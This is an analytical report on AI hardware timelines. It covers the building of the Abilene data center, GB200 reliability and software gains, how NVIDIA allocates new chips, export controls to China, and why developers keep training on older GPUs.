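### Building and filling the site

How long a site takes depends mostly on its size. Epoch AI estimates that a developer can rent hundreds or a few thousand GPUs almost immediately, while buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. Meta, for example, needed six months to add 10,000 A100s to a cluster. Housing hundreds of thousands often requires a new data center, which usually takes one to two years, and the largest sites take two to three. Epoch AI expects each tenfold increase in compute to add about a year, though it says the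 effect could be much smaller. An exception is xAI's Colossus cluster, which has more than 100,000 H100s and which xAI completed in 122 days.

Frontier runs have grown in scale. A run on 512 GPUs, like Megatron-LM's, needs no new building, but OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at a site that was an empty lot when NVIDIA announced Blackwell. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* traces the construction of this Texas campus using satellite images, filings and company statements. Land clearing began around the end of May 2024. Oracle, which owns the chips, delivered the first GB200 racks in June 2025. Building 1 was fully operational around September 26, 2025, 16 months after clearing began, and Building 2 around December 24. Each building holds about 50,000 GB200s, or roughly 700 racks.

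These dates could be off by some weeks. Crusoe, the campus's developer, declared the first phase live at the end of September, and RCR Wireless' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership* reported that both buildings were live. But a satellite image from that time still showed trucks and construction equipment around Building 2, so Epoch AI puts that building's completion three months later, in December. Oracle wrote in April 2026 that 200 megawatts were operational at the site. That matches two buildings at 103 megawatts each and supports the chip count, but it doesn't confirm the December date.

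Power could have delayed the project much longer, since large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. But Abilene already had a substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, that could supply 200 megawatts, enough for the first two buildings. The site's much larger substation was still unfinished in January 2026.

Blackwell's production troubles probably did little to delay OpenAI at Abilene. Even if NVIDIA had shipped its racks in November 2024 as planned, OpenAI could not have installed them there for about six more months, because Building 1 was only nearing completion in June 2025. The delays hurt customers whose buildings were ready, such as Microsoft. They may still have affected OpenAI indirectly, because engineers everywhere had to wait longer to find faults and tune software on full racks.

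Installation overlaps with both construction and early use. OpenAI said in *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle*, published on July 22, 2025, that it was already running early training and inference jobs at Abilene, a month after the first racks arrived. Filling Building 1 in about three months meant installing more than 50 racks a week. That was far ahead of the plan Bloomberg had reported early in the year, which, according to DatacenterDynamics, called for 16,000 GB200s at the site by the end of summer 2025 and 64,000 by the end of 2026.

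Other sites had Blackwell chips first. Oracle brought thousands of Blackwell GPUs online in its existing data centers in April 2025, according to Converge Digest's *Oracle Goes Live with NVIDIA Blackwell GB200 Racks* (2025), but a frontier run on the new chip eventually used many times more.

### Testing and early failures

NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that the company puts each GPU through more than 30 test stages during manufacturing. Data center operators then run new racks under heavy load, a procedure called burn-in, so that weak parts fail before a real job depends on them.

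*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that the copper backplane connecting the 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack remained unreliable even after extensive burn-in. Operators also complained that the tools for finding the faults were poor. Patel and Nishball urged NVIDIA to improve these tools and to require rack makers to test the hardware more strictly before handing it over.

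Faults that hardly matter in one rack can seriously disrupt a large run, because its chips work in sync and a fault in one rack can stop them all. Suppose each rack has a fault that interrupts its job once every 100 days on average. A job on 1,400 racks would then stop about 14 times a day. Developers limit the damage by saving snapshots of the model, so that they can resume from the latest one after a failure. They still lose the work done since that snapshot, plus the time it takes to find the fault and restart.

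Spare hardware also helps, but it raises costs. NVIDIA recommended keeping at least one compute tray in each rack in reserve, according to Patel and colleagues. Each tray holds four of the rack's 72 GPUs, so a developer that reserves one tray per rack pays for 5.9% more chips than it trains on.

On August 20, 2025, about eight months after the first racks had shipped, Patel and Nishball reported that not even the most capable developers and cloud companies had yet managed a large training run on the GB200 NVL72, and that all successful frontier-scale training still ran on H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs. They considered this ramp only slightly slower than those of earlier generations, and expected much better software by the end of the year.

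If no large GB200 run had taken place by late August, as their report suggests, OpenAI would have had less than four months to pretrain GPT-5.2 on that hardware, post-train it and release it in December. GPT-5.2 was one of the first models associated with Blackwell, but it was therefore more likely pretrained on Hopper. xAI had probably also not yet done a large run on the 30,000 GB200s that Elon Musk said were running there in July.

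The reliability problems were overcome. When GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, NVIDIA wrote that it and OpenAI had jointly brought a 100,000-GPU GB200 cluster into service, and that the cluster had completed several large training runs.

### What better software did for the H100

Patel and Nishball compared the GB200 with the H100, which had been in wide use for about two years. Their H100 figures came from an internal NVIDIA cluster running NVIDIA's own benchmark scripts and training software, so the results are close to the best anyone could achieve. One of Google's H100 services, for instance, had earlier trained a 70-billion-parameter model at about 10% lower utilization than average.

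| Model trained | H100s | 16-bit utilization | 8-bit utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, January 2024 software | 128 | 34% | 29.5% |
| GPT-3 175B, December 2024 software | 128 | 54% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 405B | 576 to 2,304 | about 54% | about 43% |
| Llama 3 70B | 64 | 54.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | about 2,000 | 53.7% | 35.5% |

The first two rows show the effect of software alone. Between January and December, the same 128 H100s became 57% faster in 16-bit arithmetic and 34% faster in 8-bit. NVIDIA's engineers had merged separate steps of the calculation into single programs and rewritten the communication between chips so that it used less of each GPU.

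These gains came in the second year after mass deployment began, so the earliest H100 runs got even less from their chips than later ones. The gains also seem to have tapered off, since performance on the small Llama 3 8B model rose only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025.

Adding chips reduced the speed of each chip only slightly at this scale. Utilization for Llama 3 405B stayed steady from 576 to 2,304 GPUs. For Llama 3 70B in 8-bit precision, the article gives the loss between 64 and 2,048 GPUs as 10%, but the loss calculated from the utilization figures is 7%.

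High utilization is harder to reach in a real frontier run. Meta reached 41% in 16-bit precision when it trained Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 H100s, compared with 54% in the tests. Meta's run used seven times as many chips and older software. Both contributed to the gap, but the two figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

### How fast the GB200 had to be

Patel and Nishball calculated that a GB200 costs 1.6 times as much as an H100 to buy and operate, so it must be at least 1.6 times as fast to be the better value. They put the full upfront cost for a large cloud company at $250,000 for an eight-GPU H100 server, or about $31,000 per GPU, and $3.9 million for a GB200 NVL72, or about $54,000 per GPU. Each GB200 also draws 1,200 watts, against 700 for the H100.

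The GB200's 16-bit peak is 2.5 times the H100's, well above the 1.6 times the throughput it needs to match the H100 on cost. But a mature H100 at 54% utilization delivers 534 TFLOP/s, and 1.6 times that is about 855 TFLOP/s, or 34% of the GB200's peak. So a GB200 with the utilization the H100 had in January 2024 would only just match a mature H100 on cost. If it also lost an additional 10% of its time to failures, it would need 38% utilization to match.

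### What better software did for Blackwell

Blackwell's software improved quickly too. The best public record of this is MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark in which companies train specified models to a target accuracy and submit their times. Its largest dense model is Llama 3.1 405B, for which companies run only a short stretch of training, not Meta's whole run. A submission's GPU-minutes are the number of chips multiplied by the time in minutes, and a lower figure means each chip did more work per minute.

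| MLPerf round | Blackwell GPUs | Time (minutes) | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0, mid-2025 | 2,496 | about 27 | about 68,000 |
| 5.1, November 2025 | 2,560 | 18.79 | 48,100 |
| 5.1, November 2025 | 5,120 | 10 | 51,200 |
| 6.0, June 2026 | 8,192 | 7.07 | 57,900 |

NVIDIA calculated that performance per chip rose by 42% between the first two rounds. Some of this gain came from better software, and some came from switching most of the training from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic. Blackwell's peak speed in 4-bit is twice its peak in 8-bit, so the two changes together captured less than half of the available gain. NVIDIA also had to run the last few steps in 8-bit to preserve accuracy. A developer who did not trust 4-bit training for a frontier model would have gained less than 42%.

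Microsoft set the June 2026 record by using more chips. It used 1.6 times as many GPUs as NVIDIA had in November but finished only 1.4 times as fast. Larger clusters spend more time on communication, and any software improvements since November did not make up for that.

Better evidence for later gains comes from training DeepSeek-V3 on GB300 GPUs. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few specialized parts of the network. *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Continues To Set World Records for MoE Pre-Training* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's own training software reached 1,088 TFLOP/s per GPU on 256 GPUs in November 2025 and 1,648 in June 2026, a gain of about 50% on the same hardware.

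NVIDIA explains where the last part of that increase came from, a rise from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s in three months:

- Engineers merged operations and let the GPUs work through a whole training step without waiting for instructions from the ordinary processors, for a gain of more than 8%.
- They made communication between chips overlap almost completely with computation, for another 8%.
- Faster routing of tokens to the specialized parts of the network added 5%.
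- A more even division of the model's layers among groups of chips added 4%.

Multiplied together, these improvements come to 27%, the same as the reported gain. The match is partly luck, because NVIDIA also moved some calculations from 16-bit to 8-bit and gave no separate figure for that change. But it suggests that the speedup came from many small fixes. Engineers need time on the actual hardware to make each one, so nobody can finish this work before launch.

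Even 1,648 TFLOP/s is only a third of Blackwell's 8-bit peak of 5,000, and developers who did not use NVIDIA's own software started much lower. With JAX, an open framework from Google, speed on the same task rose nearly tenfold in six months, to 1,025 TFLOP/s, according to NVIDIA. It must have started at little more than 100, about 2% of the peak. With TorchTitan, the PyTorch project's training software, speed rose about sixfold, though Mujtaba describes the starting point as a setup without any optimizations, which a serious developer would not have used for a large run.

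NVIDIA published most of these numbers and has an interest in showing that its chips keep improving after launch. It also compares the GB300's 1,648 TFLOP/s with 606 on earlier GB200 racks and attributes the difference to "a single generation". In MLPerf's June 2026 round, however, the GB300 was at most 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at equal scale. If the same ratio held for DeepSeek-V3, software would account for more of the improvement than the new chip.

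### Why early buyers get less than the peak figures suggest

Early buyers of GB200s got considerably less than the 2.5-fold speedup over the H100 that peak performance implied. In a November 2025 benchmark, Blackwell trained Llama 3.1 405B three times as fast as the same number of Hopper GPUs. Blackwell had improved by 42% since the mid-2025 round, so its speedup in that round was about 2.1 times. The benchmark also overstates new hardware's performance, because a submission lasts minutes and seldom has to recover from a failure.

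If a developer in mid-2025 had kept one tray per rack in reserve and lost an additional 10% of its time to faults, its GB200s would have been about 1.8 times as fast as H100s at 1.6 times the cost, or about 12% better in performance per dollar. With the November software, the same racks would have been about 2.5 times as fast as H100s and nearly 60% better in performance per dollar. NVIDIA claims almost twice the performance per dollar, based on rental prices and without deducting downtime.

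The 10% figure is only an illustration. In August 2025, the actual losses were evidently large enough to rule out frontier-scale runs. A chip's speed therefore becomes available later than its launch date suggests, even to a customer with full racks in a finished building.

### The run, the evaluation and the release

Once a cluster works, the length of the run is easier to predict than that of any other stage. At 41% utilization, Llama 3.1 405B should have taken Meta 66 days to train, but its GPU-hours imply at least 78. Interruptions, slower phases and stretches on fewer chips probably account for the difference. NVIDIA says runs usually take "weeks or months".

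A developer can start on part of a cluster, but a run that needs 100,000 GPUs at once must wait until all of them are ready. Abilene's first two buildings hold about that many, so OpenAI could not have pretrained Astra there at full size much before late December 2025. This is consistent with the estimate based on the release date, which puts the start between December and March. The next two buildings became operational around May 2026, probably too late for that run.

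The time between the end of training and publication varies more, from almost none for Inflection-2 to seven months for GPT-4. For GPT-5.5, the only public hint is that NVIDIA's engineers had been using it for "a few weeks" when it launched.

Safety work can lengthen this stage. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI therefore gave trusted security organizations access to the model's full abilities first, and added stronger isolation, theft protection and closer monitoring, according to 第一财经. Some of these precautions can start during training, but the final tests can only be run on the finished model.

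### Adding up the stages

The stages that normally follow one another, from design fixes to release, take 7 to 32 months in total. The first frontier models on the A100, H100 and Blackwell took 17 to 30 months, which is within that range. Data center construction doesn't have to add to the total, because it can start before the chips arrive. If builders had waited for the chips, construction would have added another one to two years.

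For Blackwell and Astra, the sequence looked like this:

| Date | Event | Months since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | NVIDIA announces the GB200 NVL72 | 0 |
| May 2024 | Land clearing begins at Abilene | 2 |
| August 2024 | Reports of the design flaw; NVIDIA confirms a new mask | 5 |
| Late 2024 | First racks reach customers | about 8 |
| End of March 2025 | Regular rack shipments begin | 12 |
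| June 2025 | First racks arrive at Abilene | 15 |
| September 2025 | Building 1 operational, about 50,000 GPUs | 18 |
| December 2025 | Building 2 operational, about 100,000 GPUs in all | 21 |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | OpenAI probably begins pretraining Astra | 21 to 24 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI releases Astra | 30 |

Twenty-one of the 30 months passed before the cluster was complete. For most of that time OpenAI was waiting for a building as well as chips, so even if chip production had ramped up perfectly, it would not have helped much unless Crusoe had also built faster.

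The stages between first delivery and the start of a run add up to 6 to 13 months. The wait was 11 months for the H100, which is within that range, and 13 to 16 months for Astra, which is at the upper end or slightly beyond it. The A100's wait of 14 months was just outside the range, and the V100's 24 months was far outside it. Chip supply probably doesn't explain the A100 and V100 waits, which leaves developers' decisions about when to train a larger model as the remaining explanation.

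## Who receives new chips first

For at least the first few months after a launch, customers want more of a new chip than NVIDIA's suppliers can make, so NVIDIA has to choose whose orders to fill first. Its choice could delay the first frontier training run on the chip, or it could affect only which developer does that run.

### Why supply starts out short

An AI accelerator needs three inputs that few factories can supply: the most advanced logic wafers, which are made into processors; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor; and advanced packaging, mainly TSMC's CoWoS process, which joins the two.

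Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Packaging and memory were therefore the main limits on output that year. The four could in principle have obtained more logic wafers by outbidding the makers of phone and PC processors, but for packaging and HBM they were competing almost entirely with each other.

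TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity about ninefold in three years, if it meets the latest forecast:

| Date | TSMC's CoWoS capacity, wafers per month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 |
| 2026, forecast in June | 120,000 to 140,000 |

The first three rows are benchmarks that Epoch AI took from industry trackers, because TSMC doesn't publish its capacity. TrendForce (2026) reported the forecast, which comes from investors. The investors expected other packaging companies to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, and the shortfall to shrink from about 20% in June to about 10% by the end of the year.

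Memory has become scarcer in the meantime. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports that the company's commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly to secure memory. About $267 billion of that falls due by January 2029. In NVIDIA's August *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress said that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would reduce its profit margins. When an analyst asked Jensen Huang to rank the constraints, he declined and said the entire supply chain was struggling to keep up.

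On the same call, NVIDIA said that customers' forecasts implied its sales would double in fiscal 2028 (about February 2027 to January 2028), but that it had enough supply to grow by only about 70%. It therefore expected to meet about 85% of demand. By November it had raised its growth forecast to about 75%, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). The true gap may be smaller, because customers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need.

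The shortage is worse for a new chip than for NVIDIA's products as a whole, because production starts from zero while most large customers want the chip at once. NVIDIA reported $107.6 billion in data center revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Rubin accounted for $20 billion of that, a record debut, but more than 80% still came from other products, mainly Blackwell.

NVIDIA also can't respond quickly to a surge in orders. Epoch AI estimates that factories make a chip's logic about 16 weeks before the finished product ships and package it about 8 weeks before. Even with spare capacity at every step, an order NVIDIA placed on launch day would take about four months to fill. In practice, NVIDIA orders much earlier. The first Rubin chips were already in the factory in August 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), a year before production shipments began.

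NVIDIA reserves packaging capacity just as far ahead. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a report by the Taiwanese outlet DigiTimes that NVIDIA had booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's capacity. If capacity grew steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month during the year, TSMC would process about 1.2 million, and NVIDIA's share would be about two-thirds. Other chip designers have to share the rest, so NVIDIA's bookings also affect how soon their new chips can reach customers.

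### What moves a customer up the queue

NVIDIA doesn't publish an order of priority, but its contracts and public statements suggest what helps.

The most obvious advantage in getting new chips first is placing a large order early. In November 2025, NVIDIA executives said they had "visibility" into $500 billion of spending on its most advanced chips over the next 14 months, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). Customers had therefore planned much of their 2026 spending before NVIDIA formally launched Rubin. In August 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, agreed to deploy another 2 million NVIDIA GPUs over eight quarters, or about 83,000 a month. Multi-year orders like this give NVIDIA the confidence to make long commitments to its own suppliers.

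A customer can back such an order by paying in advance, but NVIDIA now gives some customers with good credit ratings longer to pay for orders that ship over several quarters. This raised its average wait for payment to 60 days in mid-2026, from 45 a quarter earlier. A young AI company without such a rating has to find the money sooner or get someone else to guarantee payment.

A chip is also useless without a building and power, so NVIDIA has good reason to pass over a customer whose site is late. Huang said in August 2026 that companies often have to secure land, power and a building shell two or three years ahead. They may therefore have to commit to a site before NVIDIA announces the chip that will go into it.

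OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio is an extreme case. NVIDIA agreed in August 2026 to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations there. In return, with limited exceptions, the site's 4.25 gigawatts will power only NVIDIA systems, which OpenAI will use under 20-year leases. NVIDIA expects the first buildings to be ready in its fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028. Feynman, its architecture after Rubin, is due in 2028, so OpenAI has in effect reserved space for chips that nobody can buy yet. NVIDIA estimates that the campus could hold about 1.5 million GPUs of each generation, roughly 15 times as many as OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-6 Astra.

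Most developers rent at least some of their chips, so their place in the queue depends on their cloud provider's. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, accounted for 55% of NVIDIA's data center revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Much of the rest came from "neoclouds", younger companies such as CoreWeave that specialize in renting out AI chips. NVIDIA expected the neoclouds it supplies to have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier. Some hyperscalers rent from neoclouds because they can't build capacity fast enough themselves.

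NVIDIA also finances its customers. It said in August 2026 that it had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI labs and had arranged for six large investment firms to help raise more than $500 billion for the labs' infrastructure. It expected labs it supports with its own balance sheet to account for about a quarter of its business the following year. Critics call this circular financing, because NVIDIA's money comes back to it as chip orders. NVIDIA answers that the labs have real demand but lack the credit history to borrow on this scale, and that it could move the chips to other customers if a lab failed.

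A few developers influence a chip's design. OpenAI has said that it asked NVIDIA for features in Blackwell three years before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. That would have been around early 2023, a year before NVIDIA announced Blackwell, when H100s were only starting to ship in quantity. A developer that knows the design years in advance can plan its models and software around it, and so needs less time between delivery and a large run. This doesn't prove that OpenAI received its Blackwell chips earlier than other customers.

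These advantages tend to go together, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. A lab with a large investor can sign for a site earlier, and signing for a large site gives chipmakers a reason to consult the lab about the next chip.

### The H100 shortage of 2023

The best-known rationing of new chips began after the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, a month after the first H100 deliveries. TSMC could package few wafers then, and even at the end of 2023 its packaging capacity was about a tenth of the 2026 forecast.

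The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta and Microsoft each received about 150,000 H100s in 2023, while Google, Amazon and Oracle each received about 50,000 and CoreWeave about 40,000. If these rough estimates are even approximately right, CoreWeave, a small company that began as a cryptocurrency miner, received nearly as many H100s as Amazon, the world's largest cloud provider. NVIDIA had invested in CoreWeave in spring 2023.

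NVIDIA may have favored CoreWeave, which it partly owned and which had no chips of its own, over Google and Amazon, which design competing chips. But Google and Amazon may also have ordered fewer H100s because they had alternatives, and CoreWeave was unusually quick to install what it bought. The shipment figures fit both explanations because they don't show how many chips each company ordered.

In February 2024, Huang told investors that NVIDIA tried to allocate its chips fairly and to avoid sending them to customers whose data centers weren't ready. The second rule is easy to defend, because an idle GPU helps nobody during a shortage. "Fairly" is much vaguer. It could mean in order of application, in proportion to past purchases or according to need, and each would put customers in a different order.

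Inflection AI, which developed the first known frontier model trained on H100s, benefited from this system. NVIDIA took part in its $1.3 billion funding round in June 2023. NVIDIA had also invested in CoreWeave, the cloud provider with which Inflection was building its cluster. A few months after the funding round, Inflection was training Inflection-2.

### Complaints of favoritism

Jonathan Ross, then head of the chip startup Groq, told the *Wall Street Journal* in early 2024 that buyers were afraid NVIDIA would delay their orders if it found out they were talking to a competitor. Ross was selling a competing product, and his account doesn't show that NVIDIA delayed any orders. NVIDIA has since partnered with Groq and sells systems based on its technology.

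Competition authorities have looked into similar concerns:

- France's authority searched NVIDIA's local offices in September 2023. In a June 2024 opinion on generative AI, it expressed concern about the industry's dependence on NVIDIA's CUDA software and about NVIDIA's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. It described risks and did not find that NVIDIA had broken the law.
- In the United States, news reports in 2024 described a Justice Department inquiry into whether NVIDIA penalized customers who also bought from its rivals. The department had announced no findings by the end of 2025.
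- China's market regulator made a preliminary finding in September 2025 that NVIDIA had violated the country's antimonopoly law. The case concerned NVIDIA's 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox, which China had approved on condition that NVIDIA keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms.

The Chinese finding is the closest of the three to a ruling on allocation, but it is weak evidence that NVIDIA favored some developers over others. The regulator gave few details and announced the finding during trade talks with the United States. US export rules had also already stopped NVIDIA from supplying its best chips to China.

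NVIDIA has replied that it wins customers on merit and that they are free to choose other products. On the August 2026 call, it also said that it doesn't own a cloud and called itself "a neutral partner to every sovereign and neocloud". It is true that NVIDIA does not run a large public cloud in competition with its customers, unlike Google, which trains on its own TPUs before outsiders can rent them. But NVIDIA has a financial interest in which of its customers succeed. It has agreed to guarantee minimum revenue for some neoclouds in exchange for a share of what they earn above that level, and in July 2026 it listed $36 billion of future commitments under such agreements. NVIDIA could still allocate chips evenly, but outsiders have no way to check whether it does.

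### Vera Rubin in 2026

Oracle and CoreWeave are among the first cloud providers to receive racks of Vera Rubin, the NVIDIA platform that combines Rubin GPUs with Vera CPUs. Mujtaba reported that Oracle published photographs of its first rack on June 10 and CoreWeave followed on June 17. Both companies received the racks for validation, not for paying customers. CoreWeave said it was the first cloud provider to get a rack running and validated, while Oracle said only that it was among the first to start one up.

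The leading AI developers got early access through other routes. *英伟达披露Vera Rubin最新进展，芯片已交付OpenAI等企业* (郑, 2026) reports that NVIDIA delivered Vera CPUs to OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX in June. A CPU can't train a frontier model, but it lets engineers begin adapting their software. In July, *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) described a complete Vera Rubin rack running OpenAI workloads in NVIDIA's laboratory, so OpenAI could test its software on the new GPUs before production shipments began.

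By then, racks were also running at Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Microsoft was working with the French developer Mistral, which was installing several thousand Rubin GPUs. That many GPUs would have been enough for a frontier run in 2023, but the cluster that trained Astra was much larger.

NVIDIA began production shipments in August and said it had purchase orders from every major hyperscaler, AI cloud and server maker. CoreWeave's first customer for a Vera Rubin cluster was Cognition, which develops the coding agent Devin. Patrizio reports that Cognition started its cluster in early September, about a month before CoreWeave announced that the system was available in its cloud. Cognition measured up to 4.8 times the throughput of a GB200 system when running its model, and 3.8 times the output in reinforcement learning. The second figure concerns training, but it is weak evidence about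 pretraining, where Rubin's advantage in 16-bit arithmetic is only 1.6 times.

By mid-November, the neocloud Nebius also had racks in operation, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*. NVIDIA called the ramp the fastest in its history. Kerravala reports that hyperscalers took about a month to bring Vera Rubin into production, half as long as for Grace Blackwell. In August, NVIDIA predicted that Rubin would bring in about 20% of its data center revenue in the following quarter. The actual share was about 19%, so there is no sign of a hidden production problem like Blackwell's.

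NVIDIA expects each generation of 1.5 million GPUs in Ohio to bring it $150 billion to $200 billion, or $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, including the surrounding equipment. At those prices, the $20 billion in revenue corresponds to roughly 150,000 to 200,000 Rubin GPUs. A single customer that received all of them could have built a cluster larger than Astra's, but NVIDIA spread them over at least five cloud companies and their customers.

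As of early December 2026, no developer is known to have trained a frontier model on Vera Rubin. That is not surprising, since Rubin's first racks reached customers only in June, and the runs for Inflection-2 and Astra started about a year or more after their chips were first delivered. A run could also be under way unannounced. OpenAI did not reveal which chips it was using for Astra's pretraining until the model came out.

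### Export controls and Chinese developers

For developers in China, access to new chips has depended on governments as well as on NVIDIA. The United States restricted exports of the A100 and H100 to China in the autumn of 2022. NVIDIA then made modified chips that complied with the rules, and the United States tightened the rules to cover those too.

| Chip | When NVIDIA could sell it to China | Dense 16-bit peak, TFLOP/s |
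|---|---|---|
| A800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 312 |
| H800 | early 2023 to October 2023 | 989 |
| H20 | early 2024 to April 2025; later under license | 148 |
| H200 | under license, after a US policy change in December 2025 | 989 |

The A800 and H800 calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links between chips. This was a modest handicap for a skilled developer. DeepSeek adapted its software to the slower links and trained its V3 model, published in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. V3 came out 33 months after NVIDIA announced the Hopper architecture and took about a third as much training compute as Inflection-2, which came out 20 months after the announcement. The H20 was cut back much further, to 15% of the H100's peak speed, but its fast memory made it useful for running finished models.

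A license does not guarantee a sale. The US government began reviewing license applications for the H20 in late July 2025, but large Chinese orders did not follow. H20 sales were only about $50 million for the quarter, according to VectorShift's summary of NVIDIA's November 2025 earnings call, which cites geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors as the reasons. The Chinese government had been discouraging companies from buying the chip, so the political part of the lag comes from both governments.

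Chinese customers have received few H200s. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, NVIDIA's H200 shipments to them made up less than 1% of its data center revenue, or under $890 million. At about $30,000 per chip, that would be fewer than 30,000 GPUs. One developer with all of them could repeat Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, but would need about 250,000 H200s to match the peak speed of Astra's cluster.

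Other customers had been able to buy the H200 since 2024, so the delay for that chip was about two years. The gap in technology is larger than this delay suggests, because by the time these shipments reached China, Oracle and CoreWeave were testing Rubin, which is two generations newer and four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA now leaves Chinese sales of data center processors out of its forecasts, and 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026) lists new American export rules among the risks to its business.

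Chinese developers have also been able to get newer chips through smuggling or by renting them in data centers outside China, which US rules restricted much less than exports. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The same month, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model. NVIDIA said it had seen no evidence of the reported scheme. In February 2026, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell.

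Reports of Blackwell use in China and inquiries into smuggling continued in late 2026. If the claims about DeepSeek are correct, the controls did not keep Blackwell out of Chinese training runs entirely. Smugglers have to move racks that weigh more than a ton and need liquid cooling, or settle for smaller servers. They could plausibly get a few thousand chips this way, but secretly assembling 100,000 in one place would be far harder. The controls therefore probably do more to limit the size of Chinese runs than to prevent first use of a chip.

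### Whether allocation delays the first run

Allocation probably did little to delay the first frontier run on the H100. Training Inflection-2 took 5,000 chips, and by Omdia's estimate Meta alone received 30 times as many that year. Several companies had enough H100s for a frontier run at about the same time, and NVIDIA's choices and Inflection's good connections helped determine which of them did one first.

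If NVIDIA had turned Inflection away, the next well-documented H100 frontier run would have been Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which probably began four to seven months after Inflection-2. The actual delay to the first H100 frontier run would likely have been shorter, because other developers may have started H100 runs that they never described.

For Blackwell, other problems delayed training runs more than a developer's place in the queue did. OpenAI's site in Abilene received its first racks in June 2025, but nobody had managed a large training run on the GB200 by late August, however many racks they had. The second building, which OpenAI needed for a run of Astra's size, was ready only in December. Moving OpenAI further up the queue would have given it chips it couldn't yet use. Government allocation was the main cause of delay for Chinese developers, but they could not set the date of the world's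 first run while American developers had the same chips earlier and in far greater numbers.

Allocation could matter more for Rubin, because the largest clusters now need a substantial part of a new chip's early output. NVIDIA was shipping a little over 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month at the start of December 2026, and a cluster the size of Astra's needs about 1,400. At a constant 1,000 racks a month, the time to fill it would depend on the customer's share:

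| Customer's share of shipments | Months to receive 1,400 racks |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 |
| 25% | 5.6 |
| 10% | 14 |

Growing production would shorten all of these times, and a developer can start preparing its software long before the last rack arrives. Still, a 25% share rather than a 10% share could let a developer start its run several months sooner. If NVIDIA spreads the first year's racks evenly among many customers, no single developer may have enough for a record-sized run until production has grown considerably. Concentrating the racks on one or two developers would allow the first run to start earlier but make every other developer wait longer.

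## Why developers keep training on older chips

Developers with good access to new chips still start large runs on the previous generation, sometimes for years. Limited supply is only part of the reason. NVIDIA had A100s before any of its customers but took more than a year to begin a frontier run on them.

### How old the chips are

Chips now stay at the frontier longer than they used to, even though the gap between NVIDIA's generations has shrunk from three years to about two. The best evidence on frontier runs is Epoch AI's study of when chips were last used, which found that designs from the V100 onward lasted a median of 3.9 years, compared with 2.6 years for the seven older designs.

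The true median may be higher, because Epoch AI excluded chips that were still in frontier use, and some of those may stay in use unusually long. If the H100 matches the median, developers would train the last frontier model on it around September 2026, counting from its first deliveries in October 2022.

For notable models of all sizes, the median for designs from the V100 onward is only 2.1 years, with a range of 0.3 to 6.5 years. Many of the additional designs were never popular, so few models used them and their records end early. The lower median therefore doesn't mean that smaller developers upgrade faster.

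In 2023, a student in a mentorship program with Epoch AI's researchers started with a dataset of 746 training runs. Only 95 had enough information to study, mainly because developers seldom report how long a run took. On average, the GPU used had come out 2.54 years before the run. Developers got about half as much computing per dollar as the best available chips would have given them.

Most of these were not frontier runs. The student looked separately at runs above 10²⁰ FLOP, but GPT-3 used about 3,000 times that much. The chips in those larger runs were 3 years old on average, so larger runs did not use newer chips. The 2.54-year figure is also close to what the frontier record implies. A chip that enters frontier training 20 months after its announcement and leaves 3.9 years after its announcement is about 2.8 years old at the midpoint.

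Academic researchers are even slower to adopt new chips. Air Street Press's *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* counted 15,327 citations of the six-year-old A100 in research papers, 9,823 of the H100 and H200, and 902 of Blackwell chips.

### How the installed base turns over

A developer can train only on chips it can get, and most of the chips in service are usually not the newest. Epoch AI estimated how much of the computing power of all NVIDIA's AI chips in service came from each generation:

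| Quarter | Volta (V100) | Ampere (A100) | Hopper (H100, H200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2019 | 96% | 0% | 0% |
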